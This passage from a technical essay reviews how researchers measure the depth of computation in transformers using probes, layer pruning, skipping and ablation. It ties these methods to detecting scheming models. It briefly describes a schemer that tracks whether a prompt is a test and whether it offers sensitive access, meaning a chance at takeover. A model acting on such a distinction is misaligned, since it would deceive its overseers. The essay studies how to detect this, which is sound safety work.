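The last column, the XOR, is a linear function of a, b and r. A linear probe can find it because the residual stream still contains a and b after the layer has added r. Almost any neuron that is active on some of the four inputs and silent on others could replace r, because its output includes a multiple of the product ab, and the XOR equals a + b − 2ab. A wide layer with random weights contains many such neurons, so the XOR becomes readable one layer after a and b even if training never shaped the layer and nothing later uses the result.

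In real streams, thousands of other properties feed into every neuron and can obscure the product. The online post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* reports a test on LLaMA-2-13B with true and false statements about cities. Each statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". At layer 14, a linear probe recovered the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly, though the model has no obvious use for it.

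Random mixing alone does not seem to explain this. After the model's weights were shuffled, the probe no longer beat the 75 percent accuracy that a linear readout can reach without the XOR being computed. One commenter simulated random layers and found the XOR readable only when the input contained many copies of each property. Another ran a similar test on a different model and got at most 75 percent.

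A more plausible explanation is interference. If the same attention heads carry both properties, the network represents "Alice" slightly differently when "not" is present, and a probe can pick up the difference. The XOR would then be a side effect that takes no computation of its own. A commenter suggested instead that early layers compute many combinations in advance because some may turn out to be useful. In that case the network would use capacity on the XOR whatever the prompt required, but the probe's accuracy would be the same as under interference.

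This limits what probes can show about scheming. A sincere model may well track whether a prompt looks like a test and whether it offers access to sensitive systems. A linear probe can then detect "a real chance to take over", meaning sensitive access outside a test, in both a sincere model and a schemer, without an additional layer to combine the two signals.

### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

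Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in one small network. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes in an image, which it did with perfect accuracy. The network divides the image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and gives its answer at an extra token called CLS.

One experiment used an image with two objects, A and B, and a copy without B. Copying A's activation from a middle layer of the two-object run into the one-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, although A looks the same in both images. The activation at A's position must therefore carry something about the total. Yet linear probes could barely decode the count from object positions in those layers. In the last layers, probes at object positions were more than 90 percent accurate, but copying the activations no longer changed the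 answer. At the CLS token, probes passed 90 percent accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the activation changed the answer only in the last layers.

The first layer at which the count can be decoded would thus be too late a measure for the object positions and too early for CLS. The result also contradicts the view in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* that a property must be decodable to play a causal role, at least if decodable means linearly decodable. However, the probes had only about 750 training images for 768 numbers per token, so a better-trained probe might have decoded more from the middle layers. And, as Huang and Chang suggest, copying the CLS activation in a middle layer may fail only because attention in later layers brings in the old count from the object positions.

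Larger models show a milder form of the mismatch between the layer where a concept can first be read off and the layer where it has the most effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied a single direction in the residual stream of Chameleon-7B, a model that processes both text and images. The direction distinguished navigation puzzles from logic expressions throughout layers 0 to 15, but changing the stream along it had its largest and by far its clearest effect at layer 5.

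### Controls for probes

A probe can succeed by memorizing which words go with which label. **Control tasks** test for this by giving each word a random label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. If a probe for US states scores 95 percent at some layer and a probe for random labels scores 93, the first score is little evidence that the layer represents states. If the random-label probe scores 55, memorization is a poor explanation for the 95.

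A linear classifier can fit practically any labels when the stream contains more numbers than there are training statements. The LLaMA-2-13B test had 5,120 numbers in the stream and about 2,400 training statements. Testing on held-out statements guards against this only if the split is sound. Some probes in that test scored well below 50 percent, which the discussion attributed to splitting a small, balanced dataset. If most of the training statements about India are true, most of the held-out ones are false, so a probe that has learned to label statements about India as true does worse than chance on them.

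**Description-length probing** replaces the accuracy threshold with a measure of how easily a probe learns the property. The probe trains on the first 100 examples, predicts the labels of the next 100, retrains on all 200, and so on. Each prediction adds −log₂ p bits to the total, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. A coin-toss guess adds 1 bit, and a correct guess at 99 percent confidence adds about 0.01. Probes at layers 10 and 20 might both reach 95 percent accuracy, but with totals of 500 and 150 bits for 1,000 examples. The lower total means that the property is much easier to extract at layer 20.

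Neither method detects a probe that has learned a related property. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) illustrates this with two scores, T and T + αN, where T is the concept, N is a different property, T and N are each 0 or 1, and α is between 0 and 1. Suppose T is good service in a restaurant review, N is good food, and α is 0.8. The second score is 1 or 1.8 for reviews with good service and 0 or 0.8 for the others, so it separates them perfectly. But changing only the food from bad to good raises the second score by 0.8.

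Klein trained many probes to read the opinion of the service from reviews in which the opinions of food and service agreed 90 percent of the time. Among probes of Qwen2.5-7B with equivalent accuracy, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54 to 83 percent of the distance between good and bad service. Training on reviews without the correlation removed most of this effect, though less completely for restaurants than for other kinds of text. Removing the unwanted direction from the stream before training also helped, reducing the influence of gender on the occupation score from 22 to 7 percent in a test with biographies of surgeons and nurses.

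Correlated labels can greatly distort the measured depth. If the food and service labels agree in 90 percent of examples, a probe that uses only the food opinion predicts the service opinion correctly 90 percent of the time. If the food opinion becomes readable at layer 5 and the service opinion at layer 15, any accuracy threshold up to 90 percent gives layer 5 for both.

To test whether the network uses what a probe reads, researchers erase the decoded direction and check whether the behavior changes. For a direction v of length 1, the simplest version replaces the stream h with h − (v · h)v, which sets its component along v to zero. Early work with this method, known as amnesic probing, found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the property matters to the task. Belrose and colleagues used a similar test to defend the tuned lens. They erased, one at a time, the directions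 that most affected the lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the output.

Erasure has to remove all information about the property and nothing else, and both are hard to ensure. Behavior may survive because the network used another copy of the information, or change because the erased direction also carried something else.

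Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe whose direction does affect behavior. The probe reads truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B when the model is instructed to answer factual questions falsely. The researchers ranked dictionary features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by their effect on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 of the top 100 features were on both lists. Removing shared features changed 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many they removed, compared with 6 percent for features on only the probe's list and 1 percent for random ones. Some of this difference is expected, because the shared features were selected partly for their effect on the answer. The difference also shrank, to 12 versus 8.5 percent, when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the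 other.

**Steering** adds a multiple of the direction to the stream instead of removing it, much as Lindsey and colleagues did with the features for "California". If the answer changes accordingly, later layers can respond to that direction. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, though adding a large multiple may produce an effect the direction never has in normal operation. Probing and steering often give different results. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear readouts recovered a concept's broader category in all four models, but in Qwen3 14B the same directions often only weakly influenced the words the model predicted.

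### What the layer bounds

If a probe passes these controls and recovers a property at layer 20, the layers before that point plus one linear readout are enough to obtain the property in this network. The decodability layer is an upper bound on the serial depth at which the information is available to that readout, but not a lower bound, because the information may exist earlier in a nonlinear format or at another token position.

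The bound also does not show how much work produced the information. If a schemer's conclusion that it should play along becomes readable at layer 20, the network may have derived it in ten dependent steps, or looked it up in one step at layer 19 after 18 layers of unrelated processing. It may have used five neurons or five thousand. If the answer to a training task becomes readable at layer 40 in a sincere model and at layer 41 in a schemer, the schemer may have taken an extra step, or it may have reached the answer just as early and converted it to a readable format one layer later.

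## Deleting and skipping layers to find the depth a behavior needs

Deleting layers is a more direct test of how much depth a behavior needs than reading the residual stream is. If a behavior persists when a layer is deleted, it doesn't need that layer, at least when the other layers are present.

The **necessary depth** of a behavior is the fewest layers that can stay in place while the behavior survives within a stated tolerance. Let S be the set of layers that stay, and let score(S) be the network's score when it runs only those layers in their original order. For a tolerance ε,

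necessary depth(ε) = the size of the smallest S for which score(S) ≥ (1 − ε) × score(all layers)

If a 64-layer network answers 90 percent of a set of capital-city questions correctly and the tolerance is 10 percent of that score, the remaining layers have to answer at least 81 percent correctly.

There are about 151 billion ways to remove ten layers from a 64-layer network, but only 55 if the ten must be consecutive. Researchers can test only a small fraction of the possible sets, so the smallest number of remaining layers they find that preserves the behavior is an upper bound on the depth it needs.

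### Removing up to half the layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, cut blocks of consecutive layers out of open models with 32 to 80 layers. To choose a block of n layers, they compared the stream at the last token before the block, x, with the stream after it, y:

d = (1/π) × arccos(x · y / (|x| |y|))

The distance d is the angle between the two vectors as a fraction of 180 degrees, so 18 degrees gives 0.1. They removed the block with the smallest d, because layers that barely change the stream's direction should matter least. In some runs they then fine-tuned the network on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, which they called "healing".

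On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, accuracy stayed almost flat as the deleted block grew, then fell abruptly to the 25 percent of random guessing. The fall came when 45 to 55 percent of the layers were deleted in the Llama-2 models, about 35 percent in Mistral 7B, 25 percent in Phi-2 and 20 percent in the Qwen models. Llama-2-70B lost accuracy with any amount of pruning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. If only a small loss of accuracy is allowed, then by this method Llama-2-70B needs about 48 of its 80 layers for MMLU and close to all 80 for GSM8K.

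The choice of tolerance affects the necessary depth less when the score drops abruptly than when it declines steadily. After healing, the models' error in predicting web text rose slowly and roughly in proportion to the number of layers removed, so the necessary depth depends mostly on the tolerance chosen. If each removed layer adds 0.5 percent to the error, a tolerance of 1 percent allows two removals and a tolerance of 5 percent allows ten.

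Accuracy can also stay the same while the model's preference for the correct option steadily shrinks. Suppose the correct option leads by 4 points and each removed layer reduces the lead by 0.2. The model keeps choosing the correct option until about 20 layers are gone, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the first 19 layers removed did nothing.

Healing changes which layers seem removable. Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that removes the deepest layers except the last one. This rule did much worse than choosing the block by angle without healing, but the two rules gave nearly the same results after healing.

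### Layers a network uses and layers it could do without

Because healing changes the weights, a healed network's success shows only that some network with 48 layers can answer the questions, and that a little training is enough to get there from the original. The original network may have used more than 48 layers to answer them.

Gromov and colleagues argue that healing mainly repairs the mismatch at the cut, where a layer receives the output of a much earlier one, and teaches the model little new. This is plausible for factual knowledge because they used only a small amount of general web text. The argument is weaker when healing trains the model on the tested skill.

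In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) pruned layers from three models, then fine-tuned all the remaining weights on the original models' own solutions to GSM8K training problems. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.3 percent before pruning, 0.9 percent after it, and at most 51.5 percent after fine-tuning. Some of the recovered accuracy may come from a route through the network that fine-tuning created.

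Failure to recover is also hard to interpret, because more training might restore the behavior. Shrestha and colleagues examined Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After some further fine-tuning, its GSM8K accuracy was still only about half the original's. Its developers reported stronger results after additional stages of training. A claim that a behavior could be computed with 16 layers should therefore specify how much training is allowed.

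Researchers can avoid the problem of new weights by freezing the model. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) searched for a separate sequence of layers for each math problem, in which a frozen model's layers could be skipped or repeated. For 71.9 percent of the problems that four models already solved, a shorter sequence also gave the correct answer.

This figure probably overstates how often a shorter computation would be enough. The search counts a sequence as valid if its answer is correct, so it can succeed by luck. If each of 100 unsuitable sequences independently has a 3 percent chance of giving the correct answer, the chance that at least one does is 95 percent. Li and colleagues also found shorter sequences that corrected the answer for 34 percent of the problems the full models got wrong. Choosing one set of layers for many problems and then testing it on new ones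 would largely remove the effect of luck.

If a shorter sequence of the existing layers works reliably, those layers are sufficient without the others, but the skipped layers may still contribute to the answer in the intact network. Speed-prior arguments need to account for both the layers a behavior uses in the intact network and the fewest it could use. For a schemer's extra reasoning, the layers it uses now determine how much capacity it takes from other computation, while the fewest it could use limit how much capacity further training could free without removing the reasoning.

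### Scoring the same model in different ways

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored each pruned model on MMLU by several methods. Under likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, only removing the earliest layers did much damage. When the model had to write text until it reached an answer, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops. The layers that seemed necessary therefore depended on the scoring method, even though the questions and weights were the same.

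Song and colleagues also compared tasks, and they conclude that retrieval depends on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones. When Llama-3.1-8B had to find the value paired with a given key, removing one of the first few layers cut accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while removing a later one had little effect. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B lost more than 50 points after removing certain layers, including layers 6, 23 and 35.

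The scoring method may account for part of this contrast, because retrieval was scored by likelihood and GSM8K by generation. MathQA, a multiple-choice math test, and HellaSwag were both scored by likelihood. Removing middle layers from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy on MathQA but had a negligible effect on HellaSwag. This supports a real difference between the tasks, although the largest drop on MathQA was only about 6 points.

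The HellaSwag result also seems to contradict Gromov and colleagues, who found that any pruning hurt performance on it. But they removed blocks of layers from Llama-2-70B, so both the model and the intervention were different.

Generation is more fragile partly because errors accumulate. If a missing layer causes a fatal error on 1 percent of tokens, a 200-token solution has about a 13 percent chance of avoiding one. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that removing a single layer from Qwen3-8B caused its accuracy to collapse on AIME24, a set of competition problems that require thousands of tokens of reasoning. MMLU accuracy declined only gradually. In a separate test that limited the length of the reasoning, the model still performed fairly well without one layer, but with two or three removed, it gained little from a longer limit. Pruned models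 often fell into loops, rechecking the same case.

Accumulated errors only partly explain which tasks pruning damages. Llama-2-70B kept its MMLU accuracy through substantial pruning even when Gromov and colleagues had it write out its reasoning first. Pruning can also damage answers that take only one token. Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, for which the model had to give a single digit. Removing a quarter of the layers reduced average accuracy across three model families from 72.5 to 29 percent, and fine-tuning raised it only to 51.1 percent.

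The one-token test better measures how much depth a behavior needs within a forward pass, because the score for a long written solution also depends on how many passes the model makes and whether it corrects its mistakes.

### Skipping one layer of Llama 3.1 70B

The effect of a missing layer on the output doesn't reveal whether other layers built on its work. Csordás and colleagues measured this in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, mostly with ten GSM8K problems. They ran each problem normally, ran it again with one layer skipped, and compared what every later layer added to the stream. If c(l) is the normal contribution of layer l and c′(l) its contribution after the skip, the relative change is

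|c(l) − c′(l)| / |c(l)|

For a layer that normally adds (3, 4) and now adds (3, 1), the change is 3/5, or 0.6.

Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, but it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction mostly independently of one another. Removing one harms the prediction even though it may not be part of a long chain of steps.

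Csordás and colleagues then skipped a layer only at positions up to a randomly chosen point and measured the effect on the tokens after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network now had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. On the Dallas prompt, skipping layer 60 at "Dallas" would change the prediction for the word after "Dallas" but hardly affect the answer "Austin", which the model predicts one position later. A claim about the depth a behavior needs therefore has to specify both which layers were skipped and at which positions.

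Each value is the maximum over positions and prompts. Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum to avoid missing layers that matter only occasionally, but it lets one unusual token determine a value. With ten prompts, the broad contrast between the two halves is more reliable than the value for any particular pair of layers.

**Residual erasure** measures how many layers into the network the information at one position is still needed. It replaces the residual stream at that position, after a chosen layer, with an average over many examples and positions, and leaves the other positions unchanged. If erasing "Dallas" after layer 10 changes the answer but erasing it after layer 40 doesn't, the information the answer depends on has reached other positions by layer 40.

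Csordás and colleagues applied this to the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and the numbers for later steps were not needed in deeper layers than the numbers for earlier steps. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear, but the second half of the network again had little effect. They take this as evidence that the model does not work through the steps in successive layers. Their summary measure of depth also did not rise with difficulty.

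Erasure shows when the information has left a position, but not when the network uses it. The model could copy all the numbers to the final position by layer 16, then combine them there one after another in later layers.

### Two copies of the same step

Removing layers one at a time can make a necessary step look unnecessary. Suppose a four-layer network answers the Dallas question. Layers 1 and 2 each look up the state and add 1 to a "Texas" signal. Layer 3 looks up the capital if the signal is at least 1. Layer 4 does nothing for this question.

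| Layers removed | Texas signal at layer 3's position | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Austin |
| 1 | 1 | Austin |
| 2 | 1 | Austin |
| 3 | 2 | Wrong |
| 4 | 2 | Austin |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | Wrong |

Removing one layer at a time identifies only layer 3 as necessary, which suggests a depth of one. But the smallest set of layers that works consists of layer 3 and either of the two layers that perform the lookup, which gives a depth of two. In the intact network, three layers contribute to the answer. Only the count of two equals the number of steps that have to happen in order.

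In a similar, well-studied case, GPT-2 small should continue the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model originally favors "Mary" over "John" by 2.57 points. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three attention heads that mainly supply the name changes this lead by only 0.28 points, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

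Gong and colleagues prove that measurements on single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component, because removing either one alone has no effect. They instead remove the main heads first and then check which other components have become more important. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method using only the intact model.

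### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

Later layers can also compensate for a removal without holding an exact copy of the lost step. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 32-layer language model. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted token. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers replace the layer's output and let all later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though a removal can also disrupt later layers, which would make the total effect larger.

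Disabling attention layer 18 on one prompt made attention in layer 20 contribute more. Late MLPs, which normally reduce the leading token's score, also offset some of the loss by reducing that score less once it had fallen. When a middle layer was removed, these two responses together restored about 70 percent of the loss, so removing a layer that directly contributed 2 points would lower the score by only about 0.6.

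The model had never trained with missing layers or components, so the effect can't come from training on such gaps. *Is One Layer Enough?*, a 2026 study, found a similar effect in models that make predictions from tables. Performance dropped after a skipped layer and recovered in later layers, though in TabPFN it typically did not recover when the skipped layer was an early one.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while models processed ordinary training text. The rest of the network generally made up for only part of the removed head's contribution, but the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded that contribution. They attribute possibly 30 percent of this repair to the final rescaling of the stream, which requires no later layer to do anything new. For example, suppose a head supplies 1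 of the 10 points behind an answer, and the network divides the points by the size of the stream. If removing the head shrinks the stream from 10 to 9.5, the result falls from 10/10 to 9/9.5, or about 0.95. This is a drop of about 5 percent, although the head supplied 10 percent of the points.

A newer account questions whether "repair" is the right description. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false. They varied the signal of the one or two neurons most responsible for the judgment from its normal strength (λ = 1) through neutral (0) to reversed (−1). A backup that switches on when the signal disappears should stay inactive until the signal is weak. Instead, the contributions of later components followed a straight line:

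E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is neutral. Neutralizing the signal improves its contribution by 3 points, but only because the signal it opposed is gone. Of 81 components, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In this account, rescaling explains at most 4.5 percent of the response, much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, which used different components and texts.

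What we can conclude about depth from a surviving behavior depends on why it survived. If a backup component repeats the lost step, the network still performs that step, perhaps in a later layer. If a component that opposed the correct answer now pushes less against it, the network may have lost the step and still answered correctly because other evidence for the answer was strong enough.

### Damage from the removal itself

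Ablation can also exaggerate a layer's importance. Suppose layer 5 adds 7 to one number in the stream on every prompt, and layer 6 subtracts 7 before using that number. Layer 5 contributes nothing specific to any question, but skipping it gives layer 6 a number that is 7 too low, and the model may then answer incorrectly.

Replacing the layer's output with its average over many prompts would leave the 7 in place. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that substituting averages or outputs from other prompts removes only the information that varies across the chosen prompts, while substituting zeros can push the model far outside its usual activity. Skipping a layer is the same as replacing its output with zeros.

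If every prompt in the reference set asks for a capital, the average preserves the information that the question is about a capital, so a layer that computes this will wrongly look unnecessary. An average over varied text would remove that information.

Replacing a layer's output removes useful information, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls deletion. The artificial input can separately mislead the rest of the network, which the paper calls spoofing. Artificial inputs can also make a layer look less important than it is. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), they can activate normally inactive pathways and still produce the behavior a researcher expected.

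### A curve with a control

A careful researcher would report how well a behavior survives for each number of layers kept, instead of giving a single number. They would fix the prompts, the token position, the replacement for a missing layer's output, and a score such as the correct answer's lead over the main alternative. For each number of layers, they would then search for the set that best preserves the behavior.

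The search starts with all 64 layers and repeatedly drops the one whose removal does the least harm. This takes about 2,000 evaluations, compared with about 18 billion billion to test every possible set. The search may miss the best combination, so the curve remains an upper bound on the depth the behavior needs. The final test should use different prompts from the search, so that a set chosen because of lucky answers doesn't keep that advantage.

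The estimate also needs a control behavior, because removing 24 layers may damage the model's grasp of the prompt in general. For the Dallas question, a suitable control is to give the capital when the prompt names Texas directly. The prompts should be about equally long, and the intact model should be about equally good at both. Suppose the scores, as fractions of the intact model's, are:

| Layers kept | City to state to capital | State to capital |
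|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 48 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 32 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

With a tolerance of 10 percent, the longer question needs 40 layers and the control needs 32, but with a tolerance of 35 percent, both need 32. The curves show that the longer question is more fragile at 32 layers, which can't be seen from either pair of numbers.

Fragility alone wouldn't show that the extra lookup takes more layers, because the lookup may just be easier to disrupt. Researchers can check this by removing other sets of layers that do the same amount of damage to unrelated text. Gong and colleagues used a similar check for their backup heads. When they first removed other groups of three heads that did comparable damage, their method no longer found the backups. Shrestha and colleagues call single-layer removals "diagnostic rather than predictive". They use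 them to find possible weaknesses, which they then test by removing several layers at once.

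## Whether depth measures rise when a task needs more steps

If a depth measure tracks serial steps, it should be higher for a question with five dependent steps than for one with two. Three research groups have made this comparison in language models. Two found no rise, and the third found a small rise in some pretrained models and a clearer one after training models on the task.

### The depth score

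Csordás and colleagues condensed their layer-skipping experiments into a single number. A layer's importance, e(l), is how much skipping it up to some point in the answer changes the contributions of later layers after that point, on average. The depth score is the mean layer number, weighted by importance:

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

In a four-layer network with importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10, or 2. With importances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, it is 30/10, or 3.

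Csordás and colleagues computed their depth score on MATH, which contains competition problems sorted by difficulty, and on MQuAKE, which contains questions that require linking a known number of facts, or hops. They used 20 random examples at each level, and the score did not rise with difficulty or the number of hops. The result was the same for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. They conclude that the models process every problem with a fixed amount of depth.

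But the score is a mean layer number, so it can stay the same when a model uses more layers. Suppose a model uses layers 11 to 30 equally for an easy question and layers 6 to 35 equally for a hard one. The score is 20.5 for both, even though the model uses ten more layers for the hard question.

The score also leaves out work that matters only at the current position. If the model does all its lookups at the last position of the question and outputs the answer there, skipping the layers that do the lookups changes that prediction but may change little at later positions.

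Another weakness of the MATH levels is that they rate whole problems, which a model solves over many tokens. A harder problem may need more written steps without needing more layers for any one step. MQuAKE is a better test because the number of hops is at least known.

### Three metrics that disagree

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the layer at which a network stops building its prediction and starts refining it. The layers up to that point are its effective depth. They located the point in three ways:

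- **Cosine similarity** compares the direction of a layer's contribution with that of the stream. A negative value means that the layer mostly cancels what is there, and a positive value means that it reinforces it. Effective depth is the layer at which the average turns from negative to positive.
- **Logit-lens divergence** compares the prediction at an intermediate layer, which the logit lens gives, with the final one. Effective depth is the layer at which the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, falls below half its maximum.
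- **Top-five overlap** is the share of the final five most likely tokens that are already among the top five at an intermediate layer. Effective depth is the layer at which the share first exceeds 0.3.

They applied these to sentence completion (HellaSwag), grade-school math (GSM8K) and competition math (AIME24). For Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, the effective depths were:

| Metric | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
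|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Logit-lens divergence | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| Top-five overlap | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models do not use noticeably more layers for harder problems. By any one metric, the tasks differ by at most three layers. But the metrics differ by 15 to 18 layers on the same task, so they can't all be measuring the same quantity. Depending on the metric, this model uses about 40 percent of its layers for refinement or almost none.

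Some results for other models are hard to interpret. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the divergence metric gave 20 layers for HellaSwag, 1 for GSM8K and 24 for AIME24. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics, especially the two based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable.

The choice of tasks also limits the result. Competition math is harder than sentence completion, but nobody knows how many serial steps either takes within one forward pass. The metrics average over every token in an answer, and most of those tokens may be easy to predict. If 10 tokens in a 200-token solution each need 10 extra layers, the average rises by only half a layer.

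The same study also found that models trained to reason at length had about the same effective depth as the models they came from, although they solve much harder problems. We would expect this if the reasoning models take the extra steps by writing more tokens.

Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, reached the opposite conclusion about task difficulty. They followed models through several turns of research, coding and work with tables, and found that in later turns, skipping a layer affected more layers, and deeper ones. They attribute this to the growing complexity of the task. But each turn's input includes the turns before it, and they record the largest effect at any position. In a transformer, later tokens can't change the effects at earlier positions, so this maximum can only stay the same or grow as the input gets longer. The rise could therefore appear even if the later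 turns were simple.

The metrics disagree in the same way in their data. In Qwen3-30B, which also has 48 layers, effective depth was about 20 by cosine similarity and about 45 by either logit-lens metric. In GLM-4.5-Air, moving from research to coding raised effective depth from 13 to 34 by cosine similarity, but only from 31 to 32 by divergence.

### Family relations with two to ten links

Curth and colleagues controlled the number of steps more tightly. Each story gives a chain of 2 to 10 family relations, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and ends just before the word that relates the first person to the last. The answer is always a single token, such as "daughter", so the model has to produce it in one forward pass. They tested models with up to 14 billion parameters on 100 stories of each length.

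The logit lens showed little difference between short and long chains in most of the smaller models. But in Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

They then changed one relation in a story and used patching to find the layers at which the information leaves the changed word and arrives at the final position. The layers in between give a rough measure of the depth the model uses to move and combine the relations. This takes many forward passes, so they used at most 30 stories per setting, all ones where the change altered the model's answer.

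In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also began to arrive at the final position earlier, though not in stories with more varied relations. Pretrained models therefore seem to use more depth for longer chains partly by starting at an earlier layer. A mean such as the depth score might not rise when this happens, and could even fall.

The patching stories have a weakness as a test of serial steps. The original versions contain only brothers and sisters, and the altered versions replace one of them with a parent, an uncle or an aunt. A sibling's sibling is still a sibling, so the model only has to check whether any link in the chain is different, and it can check all the links at once, however many there are. The stories with varied relations, which showed most of the same trends, are better evidence.

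Fine-tuning made the effect clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, using either full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, or LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, in this case within the attention layers.

After full fine-tuning, accuracy on longer chains rose later in the network, especially in larger models. After LoRA, the answers to short and long chains appeared at similar depths in the logit lens. Patching, however, showed that both groups of models started combining information earlier and finished later when the chain was longer. The fully fine-tuned models used many more layers to combine it.

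Full fine-tuning produced the clearer effect, but the model could no longer predict ordinary text. Perplexity on ordinary text, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, stayed at about 16 when GPT-2 large was trained with LoRA but exceeded 1,000 after full fine-tuning. The fully fine-tuned models also did worse on chains of 11 to 15 links, which the LoRA models handled well. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that must still predict ordinary text has fewer layers available for the puzzle. If so, a frontier model may show less adaptation than a small network trained on one task, even if both can do the task.

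Any measure based on the final answer can miss computation that the network performed. Phi-4-Reasoning apparently combined the relations in many ten-link stories, but it lost most of its correct answers in its later layers. A researcher who skipped layers and scored only the output would have found almost no correct answers that skipping could remove.

### Why the studies disagree

Curth and colleagues think the earlier studies used difficulty levels that were too loose and metrics that averaged over too many tokens. This is a good explanation for the results on MATH, GSM8K and AIME24, but a less complete one for MQuAKE, where the hop counts are explicit.

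They also applied two older metrics to their own stories: the relative size of each layer's contribution and its cosine similarity with the residual stream. In pretrained models the results were mixed, even though they controlled the number of links and measured only at the final token. In the fine-tuned models, cosine similarity was markedly lower for longer chains in almost every case, which suggests that the layers were adding more new information. So better tasks alone don't make these metrics reliable, but the metrics can detect a difference when it is large enough.

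### How large a rise to expect

The number of layers a model needs does not necessarily grow in proportion to the number of links in a chain, because the model can combine some links in parallel. Suppose the model must work out from a story how someone is related to their mother's brother's son's sister. Working from the start of the chain takes three steps: a mother's brother is an uncle, an uncle's son is a cousin, and that cousin's sister is also a cousin. The model can also do it in two steps, by combining "mother's brother" into "uncle" and "son's sister" into "daughter" at the same time, and then combining "uncle's daughter" into "cousin".

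The shortcut works because combining relations is associative, so the grouping doesn't affect the result. Each round halves the number of pieces, so a chain of k links needs about log₂ k rounds. The model can't use the shortcut when it has to finish each step before it can look up the fact needed for the next.

| Links | Combining one at a time | Combining in pairs | Looking up one fact at a time |
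|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 10 | 9 | 4 | 10 |

Going from five links to ten adds only one round of pairing. To predict how many layers that adds, we also need to know how many layers a round takes.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that a transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can recognize any regular language on inputs of length n. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognize by reading from left to right. The construction combines neighboring pieces of the input in pairs, using four layers per round, and extends to other associative operations. It uses 9, 17 and 21 layers for inputs of length 2, 5 and 10. That many layers is enough, but a trained network may use fewer.

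They also trained networks with 6 to 24 layers to keep track of repeated reorderings of five objects. The number of layers needed to handle n reorderings with at least 95 percent accuracy closely followed

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

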